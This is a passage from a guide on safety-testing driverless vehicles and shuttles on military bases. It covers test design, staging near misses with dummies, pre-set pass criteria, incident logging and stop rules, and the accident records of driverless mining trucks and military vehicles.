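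### Seeing, recognising and responding

The team cannot tell from a collision with a dummy alone what went wrong, so the procedure separates three stages, which the team checks using data from the vehicle's internal network.

| Stage | What the team checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The system reports an object where the dummy is | It reports an empty road |
| Recognition | The system identifies the object correctly | It classifies the dummy as a post |
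| Response | The vehicle does the right thing in time | It identifies a person but expects them to wait, and keeps going |

Each failure needs a different repair. Uber's car in Tempe observed the pedestrian but never recognised her as one. A test that recorded only observation would have counted this as a success. One of the procedure's sample designs has this weakness. It measures only whether the vehicle observes a moving obstacle, so a vehicle that observed every dummy would get a perfect score even if it hit them all.

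A vehicle may also stop for the wrong reason. If it classifies a standing dummy as a post and brakes, it avoids the collision, but it may not allow for a real person starting to walk. The team should therefore check how the vehicle classified the object, even when it stopped correctly.

Testing more than the vehicle's response requires access to its internal data. The Army's older Aberdeen procedure calls for the sensor data before processing, the vehicle's map of its surroundings, its decisions and its planned actions. A commercial developer may refuse to share these. Some newer systems turn camera images directly into driving commands and may produce no list of objects to check. In these cases the team can measure only the response, so before signing a contract it should settle what data it will get.

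### Forcing failures

The team also needs to know what happens when part of the vehicle fails. The procedure's examples include a camera losing power, a sensor sending unexpected data, a flat tyre, a suspension failure and the loss of a cooling fan. The team triggers a failure while the vehicle drives along a straight, round a bend or through a junction. The team records how long the system takes to detect the failure and whether it identifies and responds to it correctly.

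A team that can make only a few test runs should favour failures that are hard to detect, such as a camera that keeps sending the same picture. Each picture looks normal, whereas a loss of power should be easy to detect because the camera's signal disappears. At 24 km/h, the shuttle travels 6.7 m for every second that it relies on the frozen picture.

Nobody could test every failure in every situation, so the procedure recommends simulation to limit the number of live runs. Failures that change how the vehicle handles, such as a flat tyre on a bend, are good candidates for track testing. The exclusion zone has to allow for a longer stopping distance and for the vehicle leaving its lane.

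### How many combinations there are

The procedure lists its test conditions in two tables, combined here.

| Condition | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Straight, curve, left turn, right turn, reverse | 5 |
| Added action | None, lane change, merge, braking, acceleration, deceleration | 6 |
| Speed | Five bands, from 10 mph or less to over 55 mph | 5 |
| Weather | Clear, fog, rain, snow | 4 |
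| Road condition | Dry, wet, snow, ice, flat, hilly, dust | 7 |
| Light | Daylight, night, twilight, dawn, dusk | 5 |
| Obstacle | None; a static or moving animal, child, adult, cyclist, vehicle or object; signs; a forced failure | 15 |
| Surface | Paved, gravel | 2 |

The first two rows give 30 combinations and the other six give 21,000, which multiply to 630,000. At ten minutes a run and eight hours a day, testing them all would take about 36 years, with tests every day. Counting static and moving obstacles together reduces the number to 378,000. Some combinations are unrealistic, such as merging in reverse at over 55 mph.

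The tables also leave out important combinations. "Hilly" and "wet" are both road conditions, so a team that picks one setting from each row will never test a wet hill, where the vehicle needs more room to stop. Forced failures are in the same row as people, so no run has a camera fail while a child is in the road. Giving slopes and failures their own rows would fix both problems but add still more combinations.

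The procedure's tables are guidelines, and the team is meant to keep only what suits the vehicle's job. The team then uses *design of experiments*, a set of statistical methods for choosing which runs to make. One sample design tests two levels of visibility, three obstacles and three speeds, which makes 18 combinations. With six runs of each, the total is 108 runs.

This design assumes that the vehicle succeeds about 85% of the time, and is meant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. It would probably detect a fall in the success rate from 85% to 65% in fog, but it could easily miss a fall to 80%. That smaller fall would still mean a third more failures, which matters if the obstacle is a person.

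A second sample design uses 96 runs to measure how quickly the vehicle responds to static obstacles. Its stated assumptions are about success rates rather than response times, so a team should recalculate the number of runs before using the design.

### Covering every pair of settings

Another way to choose runs is *pairwise testing*, in which every pair of settings from different rows appears in at least one run. It can expose faults triggered by only two conditions, such as a child and darkness. The eight rows contain 998 such pairs. Each run covers 28 of them, so the team needs far fewer than 630,000 runs.

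The two longest rows determine the minimum number of runs. Fifteen obstacles and seven road conditions make 15 × 7 = 105 pairs. Each run has one obstacle and one road condition, so it covers only one pair. The team therefore needs at least 105 runs, and possibly more once it has replaced the absurd combinations. At ten minutes each, 105 runs take 17.5 hours, plus any time spent waiting for snow and fog.

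Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide. For example, the shuttle might fail to see a child only at night on a wet road. Obstacle, road condition and light have 15 × 7 × 5 = 525 combinations, so 105 runs leave at least 80% of them untested. Covering every three-way combination across all the test factors would take at least 15 × 7 × 6 = 630 runs.

The pairwise set can also miss a fault that appears only some of the time. If the shuttle hits a moving child dummy on a wet road in one run out of five, and the set includes that pair only once, the fault has an 80% chance of going unnoticed. The 108-run design repeats 18 combinations but leaves out the rest. A team could start with the pairwise set, then repeat the runs in which the vehicle failed or nearly failed. A later section covers how much a series of successful repeats proves.

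Covering every pair also does not prove that the team has tested enough. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that testing with chosen scenarios has no established stopping rule and does not measure the remaining risk. Such testing can also lead a team to fix the wrong faults, because repairing several that would each appear once in 5,000 years may improve safety less than repairing one that appears every five years. A base programme should therefore prioritise situations that occur often on its own route.

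### What the Army procedure leaves out

The US Army Test and Evaluation Command states several limits:

- The procedure doesn't include the basic tests of braking, steering and speed.
- It covers several driverless vehicles working near each other, but not vehicles working together. A convoy in which trucks follow a leader needs other tests.
- It excludes driver aids that need the driver's full attention, such as cruise control.
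- It gives no guidance on licensing and no recommendations for operating on real public roads.

Completing every run therefore does not give a vehicle permission to leave the site. The procedure also sets no general pass mark. It allows the test officer to repeat runs after a software change but doesn't require it.

### Choosing scenarios by difficulty

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test developed at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The test's first part resembles a driving licence exam and checks separate skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The second puts the vehicle through whole trips in simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes.

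To choose cases for the licence-style exam, the researchers described each situation with a few numbers. For a cut-in, these were the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds. They took 11,701 real cut-ins from recorded traffic and calculated how hard a driver would have to brake to avoid a collision in each. They discarded cases that needed little or no braking and cases where no driver could avoid a collision, then sampled from the rest, choosing more of the difficult ones.

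This method uses track time much better than picking settings at random. It also attaches a 95% confidence level to a pass, but that figure relies on the assumption that a vehicle that handles one case will handle similar ones. Learned software can fail in a narrow range of conditions between two cases that it passes, so a base commander shouldn't read the figure as a 95% chance that the vehicle is safe.

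The traffic test deals with the rarity of crashes by making other simulated drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do. It then corrects for this:

*weight of a trip = probability of that traffic behaviour in real life ÷ probability in the simulator*

Suppose real drivers make a certain dangerous turn once in 10,000 opportunities and simulated drivers make it once in ten. A crash caused by that turn then counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The researchers can observe many crashes in a short time and still estimate the crash rate in normal traffic, if the simulated drivers behave realistically.

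Waymo draws its scenarios from a wider range of sources, including national crash databases, situations its drivers met on public roads, new software functions and staff suggestions. In *The Waymo Driver's training regimen*, the company reports a library of over 40,000 scenarios. In one, a person walks out of a portable toilet into the street. Waymo's closed course occupies 113 acres of the former Castle Air Force Base in California and has suburban driveways, roundabouts and a railway crossing. After staging a scenario there, Waymo can run hundreds of variations in simulation.

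A base team could build a smaller library in the same way, using the base's accident log, its supervisors' interventions and the memories of people who drive there. These sources may cover situations that a civilian crash database is unlikely to include, such as a platoon running in formation.

### Staging a near miss safely

Each difficult scenario requires someone or something to get in the vehicle's way. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how the company does this when people are driving the other vehicles:

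1. A test coordinator assigns the roles, and a second coordinator checks the plan.
2. The crew does dry runs in which only one vehicle or person moves at a time.
3. The crew marks the last point at which the test vehicle can brake, and a line that the other participants must not cross.
4. The participants practise getting clear after the encounter.
5. Everyone performs the encounter together.

The crew can leave a comfortable gap between the vehicles. Engineers then build a simulation from the recorded sensor data and move the other vehicle closer or make it faster until a collision becomes likely. The company designed these precautions using STPA, the method described earlier for finding unsafe commands.

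Soft dummies let testers continue a run until the vehicle hits one. The US Army's adult dummy is 6 feet tall and its child dummy is 3 feet 10 inches. Both wear a black shirt and blue trousers unless the testers change the clothes to suit the surroundings. On a base, some dummies should wear camouflage.

A robot platform moves the dummy. Mcity uses low, flat platforms that carry a dummy child or an imitation car, and the test vehicle can drive over the platforms without damaging them. Satellite receivers on the vehicle and the platform let the platform adjust its movement until the distance and speed match the planned case. If the dummy instead set off at a fixed time, a shuttle arriving one second late would have an extra 6.7 m to stop.

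At the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, a cable pulls soft pedestrian and cyclist targets into the vehicle's path. The staff also fit robots to the steering wheel and pedals of expendable vehicles, so nobody has to sit in a vehicle that may be hit. Repeatable tests make it easier to compare two software versions. A Yuma supervisor goes further in Henderson's *Yuma Proving Ground at the forefront of autonomous vehicle testing* (2022), saying "Repeatability gives you validity," but a dummy that reflects radar differently from a person will give the same wrong result every time.

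The team should therefore check its equipment before relying on the results. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that test results are useful as evidence only if the team also validates and documents its targets and measuring tools. A simple first check of a dummy is to isolate the shuttle's drive, stand a person and then the dummy in the same places, and compare what the system reports for each.

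Robot platforms also have limited forward and sideways speed. Waymo found that this could rule out some track tests of motorway driving for heavy trucks, and those scenarios then need more simulation. The same likely applies to the Army's supply trucks.

Mcity can also combine a real vehicle with simulated traffic. The vehicle drives on an otherwise empty track while its software receives the positions of simulated cars. In one run, a simulated car ran a red light and "hit" the real one. This is a safe way to test decisions in heavy traffic, but these runs didn't test whether the software could detect other cars with the vehicle's own sensors.

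In some of Waymo's track tests, the driver stays behind the wheel and lets the vehicle hit a soft dummy, because braking would hide what the software would have done. A supervisor who does this all week may hesitate when a real person steps out, so a programme should consider using a separate crew for the dummy tests.

### What the track and simulation tests found

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Mcity test to Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. In simulation, the system passed the tests for six of the 14 skills. The researchers ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failing that skill. The table shows some of the results.

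| Skill | Cases | Collisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crossing | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Make a left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |

The two pedestrian results matter most for a base, because soldiers often cross where there is no marked crossing. A team that had tested only marked crossings would have recorded 150 runs without a collision and might have concluded that the system was safe around pedestrians.

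The researchers also gave the system the exact position of every road user. In the Army's terms, this removed the observation and recognition stages, so these failures came from the system's response. The same software could do worse with real cameras and lidar.

In the traffic test, the system crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for an average human driver. The researchers support this estimate by showing that their simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones. That evidence is limited because they had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match real crash statistics. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, the system would still crash far more often than a person. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware.Universe may be less capable than commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result shouldn't count against a commercial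 shuttle.

On the track, a Tesla Model 3 passed all ten of its cases. Five involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and five involved a child dummy crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The simulated exam used 99 and 33 cases for these skills, so the results don't support a ranking of the two systems. Liu and colleagues intended the track runs only to show that the method works with real vehicles.

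Before removing the drivers from its cars in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran a much larger evaluation. It covered over 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% of which involved a possible collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The company repeated about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software to check that the simulator predicted at least as many collisions as actually happened. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, report that the software met the company's criteria, but they give no collision totals.

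Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a test driver had taken over on the road and another road user had caused the conflict. Its existing scenario library did not cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. Waymo had been testing on roads for over ten years, so a new base programme should expect its first list of scenarios to miss even more.

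Track tests can also define where and when a vehicle should operate. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* (Rampilla, Freistuhler and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a Level 3 prototype in Ohio before it went onto rural public roads. The tests covered each function of the system, including finding its position, planning a route, detecting objects, avoiding collisions, following other cars and crossing different types of junction. Soft targets and robot platforms took the place of other road users.

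The main aim was to find the system's limits. The team used these to set operating conditions for when the operator on board should engage the system and when to switch it off. A base can use its results in the same way. For example, if a shuttle stops reliably for dummies by day but not at dusk, the supervisor should drive it manually at dusk until the developer has fixed the fault and the team has tested the repair.

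### Setting the pass criteria in advance

The Aberdeen procedure defines success and failure in the test plan because a near miss is easy to excuse afterward. Testers might decide that the dummy moved a little early or that the sun was low. If the contract doesn't supply criteria, the team takes them from a military standard, a law or another authoritative document.

Industry practice is less uniform. Song, Gao and colleagues (*In the Driver's Seat*, 2026) interviewed testing specialists at nine companies. One company compared results with requirements set before the test campaign. Two others relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Experience helps engineers choose scenarios, but if they also use it to decide what counts as a pass, an outsider can't check the decision.

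The criteria have to allow for what is physically possible. The automatic brake on the shuttle from the earlier example needs about 8 m to stop it from 24 km/h, so a test at that speed can't require the shuttle to avoid hitting a child-sized dummy by braking alone if the dummy enters its path much closer than that.

| | Dummy steps out 15 m ahead | Dummy steps out 5 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Can the shuttle stop in time? | Yes | No |
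| Pass | It stops at least 3 m short in every run | It hits the dummy at no more than 20 km/h in every run |
| Fail | It stops closer, hits the dummy or needs an intervention | It hits the dummy faster or needs an intervention |
| Invalid run | The dummy moves at the wrong time or a recorder fails | The same |

The second test is worth running even though the shuttle can't avoid the dummy, because it shows whether the shuttle brakes promptly. Passing it doesn't show that a child would be safe, since an impact at nearly 20 km/h could still cause serious injury.

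A rule that fails a vehicle only for collisions is too lenient. In six of 150 runs of Mcity's pedestrian-crossing tests, the system drove into the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it, and still passed. An earlier Mcity proposal (Mcity, 2021) also scored whether the vehicle obeyed traffic laws, kept to its path, drove fast enough and avoided needless hard braking. A team that adopts such scores should keep them separate from the safety result, so that high scores can't offset a near miss.

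Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. In each group of similar scenarios, the software must have no more collisions or serious injuries than the model, so good results with cars cannot offset poor results with pedestrians. But the model's reaction times come from drivers of passenger cars, so a programme testing army trucks would need new reaction-time data before using the model.

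The plan should also state how the team will respond to a failure, for example by suspending testing, asking for a repair or narrowing the operating conditions. If the team decides this only after a failure, deadline pressure may influence the decision.

### How a test series goes wrong

Good criteria don't help if the developer can prepare for the exact test. Engineers who know that the dummy always wears blue trousers and steps out beside the same cone may adjust the software until it passes, without improving its response to anyone else. The team should keep some scenarios secret from the developer and choose the dummy's clothes, position and timing on the day of the test. Once the developer has seen the data from a secret scenario, the team needs to replace that scenario.

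Random traffic makes this kind of preparation harder and can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. In Mcity's simulations, Autoware.Universe sometimes got stuck in a roundabout when another car edged in at a particular position. The researchers reported the fault and the developers fixed it.

Repeating a test until the vehicle passes can also give a misleading result. Suppose a vehicle stops correctly in 90% of runs and the test requires ten successes in a row. It has a 35% chance of passing at the first attempt, but a 72% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even with no improvement to the software. The final report should therefore list every attempt. The team may discard a run only for a reason it listed beforehand, and should decide whether to do so before looking at how the vehicle performed.

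Repeating a test is reasonable once the developer has found and fixed the cause of a failure. Failures that nobody can reproduce are harder to handle. One tester told Song and colleagues that some critical failures occur only occasionally and are difficult to repeat under identical conditions, and the people interviewed had no general solution. If a shuttle fails to stop for a dummy once and then stops correctly 20 times, the team should still record one failure in 21 runs and keep the fault open until someone can explain it.

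If the software changes during the test series, the early and late results apply to different versions of the vehicle. Even a change that makes the vehicle more cautious can have unexpected effects. In a Waymo comparison, a new version braked earlier and harder than the previous one for some pedestrians but had more simulated collisions with them. The previous version had often passed close to the pedestrian without touching them. Waymo accepted the new version because it still met the criteria and drove more cautiously.

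The team should switch off automatic updates, including those to maps and sensor settings, for the whole series. If the developer has to change something, the safest course is to start the series again. If there isn't enough time for that, the team can repeat a fixed set of runs that covers every main skill and everything the change was meant to improve. It should then report each version's results separately, and not add the old version's successful runs to the new version's total.

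## Recording and investigating incidents

A team needs to log which software version was driving so that it can keep each version's results separate. It also needs to record what the vehicle detected, what the supervisor did and how close anyone came to harm. An intervention may be over in two seconds, and witnesses often disagree about the order of events, so the team has to rely on its recordings.

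### What to log

The US Army's 2020 test procedure calls for video of the entire test, from outside the vehicle and, where applicable, inside it. Testers must also record the vehicle's serial number, data from its internal network, the strength and delay of the radio signal, and every failure. The list of required data doesn't include the supervisor's actions, so testers have to add them for a supervised trial.

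| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Video of the surroundings | Where was the soldier, and could the supervisor have seen them? |
| Cabin video | Was the supervisor watching the road? |
| Data from the internal network | Did the system detect the soldier, and when did it brake? |
| Versions of the software, map, settings and hardware | Could other vehicles have the same fault? |
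| Supervisor's use of the pedals, steering and stop button | Who braked first, the supervisor or the software? |
| Radio signal strength and delay | Did the stop command arrive in time? |
| Light, visibility, rain and road surface | Was the vehicle within its operating conditions? |

All the recorders' clocks need to be synchronized. If the cabin camera's clock is half a second fast, the recordings could show the software braking before the safety driver when the driver actually braked first, and the team would credit the software with a stop it didn't make. The team can check for this by tapping the brake pedal in view of the camera at the start of each session and comparing the time on the video with the time in the vehicle data.

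The supervisor should explain each intervention soon afterwards, before seeing the data. Writing the explanation during the drive would take their eyes off the road, so they need a button to mark the moment. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in the control rooms of driverless mines, where overworked controllers had to report on their shifts by hand although their systems could already capture much of the data.

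### What counts as an incident when nobody is hurt

Mines in Western Australia use driverless haul trucks to carry ore and waste rock around open pits. The state mining regulator's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), lists events specific to driverless vehicles and whether a mine must report each one.

| Event | Must the mine report it? |
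|---|---|
| A malfunction takes the vehicle outside its designated area | Yes |
| The vehicle starts before the "all clear" | Yes |
| It fails to stop, turn or change speed when commanded | Yes |
| It hits a person, a vehicle or property | Yes |
| It has a near miss with an oncoming vehicle | Possibly |
| It unexpectedly switches between autonomous and manual mode | Possibly |
| It responds abnormally during a test | Possibly |
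| It fails to start | No |

The code refers to a 1994 law, and the regulator has told Mining Monthly that it is reviewing the code to match newer legislation. A test site can still use the list as a starting point, but it should change each "possibly" to "yes" because the tests are meant to find abnormal responses.

The site also needs its own definition of a near miss. The Western Australian summaries include vehicles that stopped 3 or 4 metres apart, which is very close for haul trucks, but a shuttle on a base street may pass within 2 metres of people on the pavement all day without any problem. A better definition for a base is an event in which only hard braking, quick movement or luck prevented a collision. Luck includes a crossing being empty when the shuttle fails to give way. The shuttle has made the same error as if a soldier had been crossing, so the team should log it.

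The log should also include events that the driving software did not cause. At the Brockman 4 iron ore mine, a technician was working on a driverless truck when the truck moved and crushed a parked vehicle. According to AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle*, neither autonomous nor remote operation is believed to have caused the movement. A log limited to software errors would omit this event, which could have killed someone.

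### Events that should stop testing at once

The team should write its stop rules before the first run. These could serve as a starting point:

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The vehicle hits anything other than a test target | Stop every vehicle with the same software |
| It moves without a command, fails to stop, leaves its route or changes mode unexpectedly | Stop every vehicle with the same software |
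| An emergency stop, brake or speed limiter fails | Stop every vehicle with the same part |
| Someone enters the exclusion zone | Stop all vehicles until the zone is clear and the team knows how the person got in |
| The supervisor misses a real hazard | Stop that vehicle and relieve the supervisor |
| A recorder fails | End the run |
| The supervisor corrects a known fault with room to spare | Finish the run and review it the same day |

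Stopping the whole fleet can be justified even after one harmless event, because vehicles with the same software may share the fault. In 2014, a mine suspended its driverless fleet after a truck drove up an earth bank. The driver calibrating the truck had apparently switched it to manual mode by accident 15 seconds earlier, but nobody could have known this until someone examined the event. In 2018, after a driverless drilling rig hit a parked vehicle, another mine stopped its remaining driverless rigs while it tested their hazard detection.

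Testing should resume only after the team has found the cause, tested a remedy and got the agreement of the official who accepted the original risk. If nobody can find the cause, that official should assume the fault is still there.

Strict rules also give people a reason not to report incidents, because a safety driver may not want to idle ten vehicles over something that looked minor. The team can reduce this problem by having the vehicle automatically flag every takeover, hard stop and loss of signal, then comparing the flags with the supervisors' reports. At one Western Australian mine, recordings showed a car crossing a junction less than 10 metres from a driverless truck, which had braked to avoid it. The car's driver had not stopped or reported the event.

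### Mishap classes and official investigations

US military sites classify a mishap by the harm it causes, under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019). Classes A, B and C use nearly the same injury criteria as the Catastrophic, Critical and Marginal categories in MIL-STD-882E, so any death is Class A. Class D covers lesser mishaps.

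Property damage can also determine the class, so a crash that destroys expensive sensors may rank above one that puts a soldier in hospital for a night. The Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) notes that the Class A cost limit rose from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989, and it introduced a further revision. Anyone comparing Class A totals from different periods has to allow for these changes, and a programme should look up the current limits.

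A near miss causes no injury or damage, so it falls outside Classes A to D. If a shuttle sets off as a mechanic walks in front of it and the mechanic jumps clear, the commander has no reason under these classes to investigate. The test plan should therefore require an investigation for any event on the stop list.

Several bodies may investigate a serious mishap at once. The Marine Corps coordinates its safety investigations with separate administrative ones, according to Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07*. A safety investigation is meant to prevent similar mishaps, while an administrative one can also establish who was responsible. Witnesses who fear punishment may say less, so investigators should explain which kind of investigation they are conducting.

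An investigation on a test site might proceed as follows:

1. Help anyone who is hurt, stop the other vehicles and make the one involved safe to approach.
2. Copy all the recordings before anyone restarts or updates the vehicle, and give a copy to someone independent of the developer.
3. Photograph the scene and measure the light, weather and road surface.
4. Interview the witnesses separately, before they see the video.
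5. Combine the recordings and interviews into one timeline.
6. Try to reproduce the event on a closed course or in simulation.
7. List the immediate cause and everything that allowed it to happen, with a named person responsible for each remedy.
8. Update the hazard tracking system and ask the accepting official whether testing may resume.

The developer's engineers will usually have to help read the data, although they have an interest in the outcome of the investigation. The contract should therefore give the base the original files and the software to open them.

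### A near miss that began with the wrong explanation

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss at a Western Australian mine in December 2019 that shows the value of a full timeline. The state regulator published the report under a later name.

A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and sent two operators to drive them away. Both trucks were still connected, but they had stopped because the control system had created a protective zone around nearby vehicles that had lost their connection.

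Staff then began deactivating the vehicles in the area, believing no driverless truck there could move. Deactivating the last disconnected vehicle removed the protective zone, so both trucks resumed their previous command. They sounded their horns and drove forward as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

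The regulator's first short summary attributed the stop to lost communication with the two trucks. If the investigation had ended there, the mine might have repaired its wireless network but left the real danger in place: a stationary truck could start again without warning the people around it until the last moment.

The full report lists seven contributory causes. The operators hadn't checked the lights that showed each truck's mode, and the trucks didn't detect people about to board. Staff could also override a critical safety function, and earlier communication problems may have made them less wary. Retraining the two operators would have addressed only some of these causes. The regulator told mines to define the states in which a truck is safe to approach and to make sure people in the field can recognise them.

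The report appeared almost 17 months after the event. A base can't wait that long, so it needs a temporary rule within hours, such as isolating a vehicle's drive before anyone approaches it.

### Crashes outside the federal reporting order

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. Its Standing General Order includes prototypes, but only on "publicly accessible roads", a criterion also listed in Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021). The order therefore does not cover a crash on a closed course where the public has no access.

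Roads on a gated base are harder to classify. Guards turn strangers away, but families, contractors and visitors may use the roads every day. A programme should ask NHTSA for a written answer instead of assuming the order applies. The duty to report falls on companies named in the order, so the base should also check whether the company running the trial is one of them.

NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules in June 2025, although Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says their basic structure stayed the same. Companies originally had one day to report a qualifying crash. According to NHTSA, they now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, triggers an airbag or involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Some crashes that only damage property also qualify.

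A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A base should use the same rule for its own log. The Tempe system disengaged a fraction of a second before impact, so a log limited to crashes with the system engaged at impact would have left out that fatal crash.

NHTSA's order covers only crashes on publicly accessible roads, so a lack of crashes in its data is not evidence that a vehicle was safe on a base or closed course. A vehicle could have crashed several times at a proving ground and have no entries. The order also does not cover near misses, so most interventions would be missing even if base roads counted as publicly accessible.

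The military's published documents don't fill this gap. The Aberdeen procedure warns of uncommanded movement but gives no rate, so nobody can use it to estimate how many injuries or near misses driverless vehicles have caused on military sites. A commander considering a vehicle that has run on other bases should ask those bases for their complete logs, including the distance driven. An authority can publish this sort of information. In Western Australia, WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents* includes short accounts of mine vehicle incidents with no injuries, such as one in which a vehicle rolled nearly 5 metres backwards after losing brake pressure.

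### What happened with driverless haul trucks

Mines provide the longest record of driverless vehicles on restricted sites. Driverless trucks have worked in surface mines for over ten years. In 2022, Australia had 706 of the world's 1,070. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 incident summaries that the Western Australian regulator published for January 2010 to May 2021.

In the most common type of incident, with 18 cases, a human-driven vehicle entered a driverless truck's path. The truck braked, but seven cases still ended in a collision. One happened at night in 2014, when a control-room operator directed a truck to turn at a junction. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains that the junction was in the control system but nobody had marked it on the ground. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected an approaching water cart but couldn't stop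 in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

The cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. In other cases, drivers misread such a screen or looked at it instead of the road. A base that plans to warn drivers through a tablet should expect both problems. It should also mark any new junction or turning area on the ground before adding it to the vehicle's map.

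Ten summaries describe trucks losing grip on wet roads. In some cases the mine had wetted the road with a water cart. One truck slid on a watered ramp and came to rest against an earth bank, and an engineering analysis found that it had "operated as designed". In 2019, rain at the Jimblebar mine caused an empty truck to slide into the path of a loaded one, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Neither truck had anyone aboard.

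Control-room staff could slow the trucks in such conditions, but they can't see the road surface directly and depend on people in the pit to describe it. The regulator told Fully Loaded that verifying local conditions is critical. A base that supervises its vehicles remotely needs someone on site with the authority to report ice or mud and have the vehicles slowed.

Several other incidents began when a stopped truck could move again, as in the near miss of December 2019. Earlier that year, a truck at a Fortescue mine stopped while reversing because its wireless connection failed. After the connection returned, it reversed into a parked truck. The company's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some kind of communication error. In Queensland, a truck hit an excavator after communication returned, as reported in Mining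 Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine*. The excavator's operator had left the cab while communication was down and couldn't move the boom away in time.

These counts show what can go wrong but not how often, because the regulator chose which incidents to summarise and the summaries don't give total hours driven. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) gives rates for one mine, using 998 incidents recorded since 2013. In the 2014 to 2018 financial years, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, about 11% lower. The most common hazard was the driver's awareness for trucks with drivers and the condition of the road for driverless trucks.

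Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the mine's overall incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years in which it introduced driverless trucks. Both figures could be correct, because the 11% is a difference between two kinds of truck and the 90% is a change across the whole mine over time. Better roads, training or procedures could have helped both kinds of truck, so a base shouldn't attribute the whole 90% to automation. The 11% difference is the fairer comparison, though the two kinds of truck may have done different work, and it counts minor and serious incidents equally.

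The mining company Rio Tinto says its driverless sites have about a tenth as many near-collisions as its other sites. But accounts of individual accidents can conflict. After a union reported two accidents at Chile's Escondida mine in August 2025, the mine's owner, BHP, said one had happened in March (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*). A dated log open to an outside inspector would settle such a dispute.

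The mining record is more relevant to a base's supply trucks than to its shuttles. Mines can separate driverless trucks from most people on foot and fit tracking equipment to the other vehicles. A shuttle on a base street has to detect pedestrians who carry no tracking equipment, and years of haul-truck driving are weak evidence that it can detect them.

### The baseline of ordinary military driving

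A driverless vehicle's record also needs to be compared with that of human drivers. In a 2021 report, the US Government Accountability Office counted 3,753 noncombat accidents involving Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles from 2010 to 2019, with 123 deaths, according to *Fort Bragg Soldier Killed in Humvee Wreck as Congress Weighs Safety Overhaul* (Beynon and Kheel, 2021). About 9% of the accidents caused serious injuries or more than $500,000 in damage.

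Most of the accidents happened by day, on roads or in car parks. The GAO blamed many on overconfidence, complacency and driver error, and drivers had often received rushed or minimal training. A driverless vehicle might avoid some of these mistakes, but the accident totals don't show how many accidents it would prevent. The totals don't include distance driven, so nobody can calculate a rate per kilometre from them. They also cover tactical vehicles such as Humvees, which makes them a poor comparison for a shuttle or an ordinary staff car.

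Driverless vehicles and crewed military vehicles also differ in how their incidents are recorded. In 2021, Congress was still considering a pilot programme to find out whether combat vehicles could carry data recorders like those on aircraft. A driverless vehicle that records every hard stop will therefore appear to have more minor incidents than a Humvee whose driver reports only crashes. Comparing deaths and serious injuries is fairer because they are much harder to overlook.

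More recent figures come from ABC News' *US soldier dies after being run over by armored vehicle* (2026). The Army has averaged about two vehicle-related deaths a month since 2020, compared with about one a month in the GAO's count for the Army and Marine Corps together. The newer figure may include kinds of vehicle that the GAO left out, so the difference is not evidence that the death rate has doubled. The Army lost 31 soldiers in training accidents of all kinds in 2025. Most of the deaths on the ground involved military vehicles, often in rollovers.

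Rollovers still kill soldiers. In September 2026, a soldier died at Fort Hood in a rollover involving a Humvee modified for medical evacuation (Barrett, 2026, *Soldier identified following rollover crash at Fort Hood*). Using an empty driverless supply truck removes the risk to a crew in a rollover, but not the risk to people on foot.

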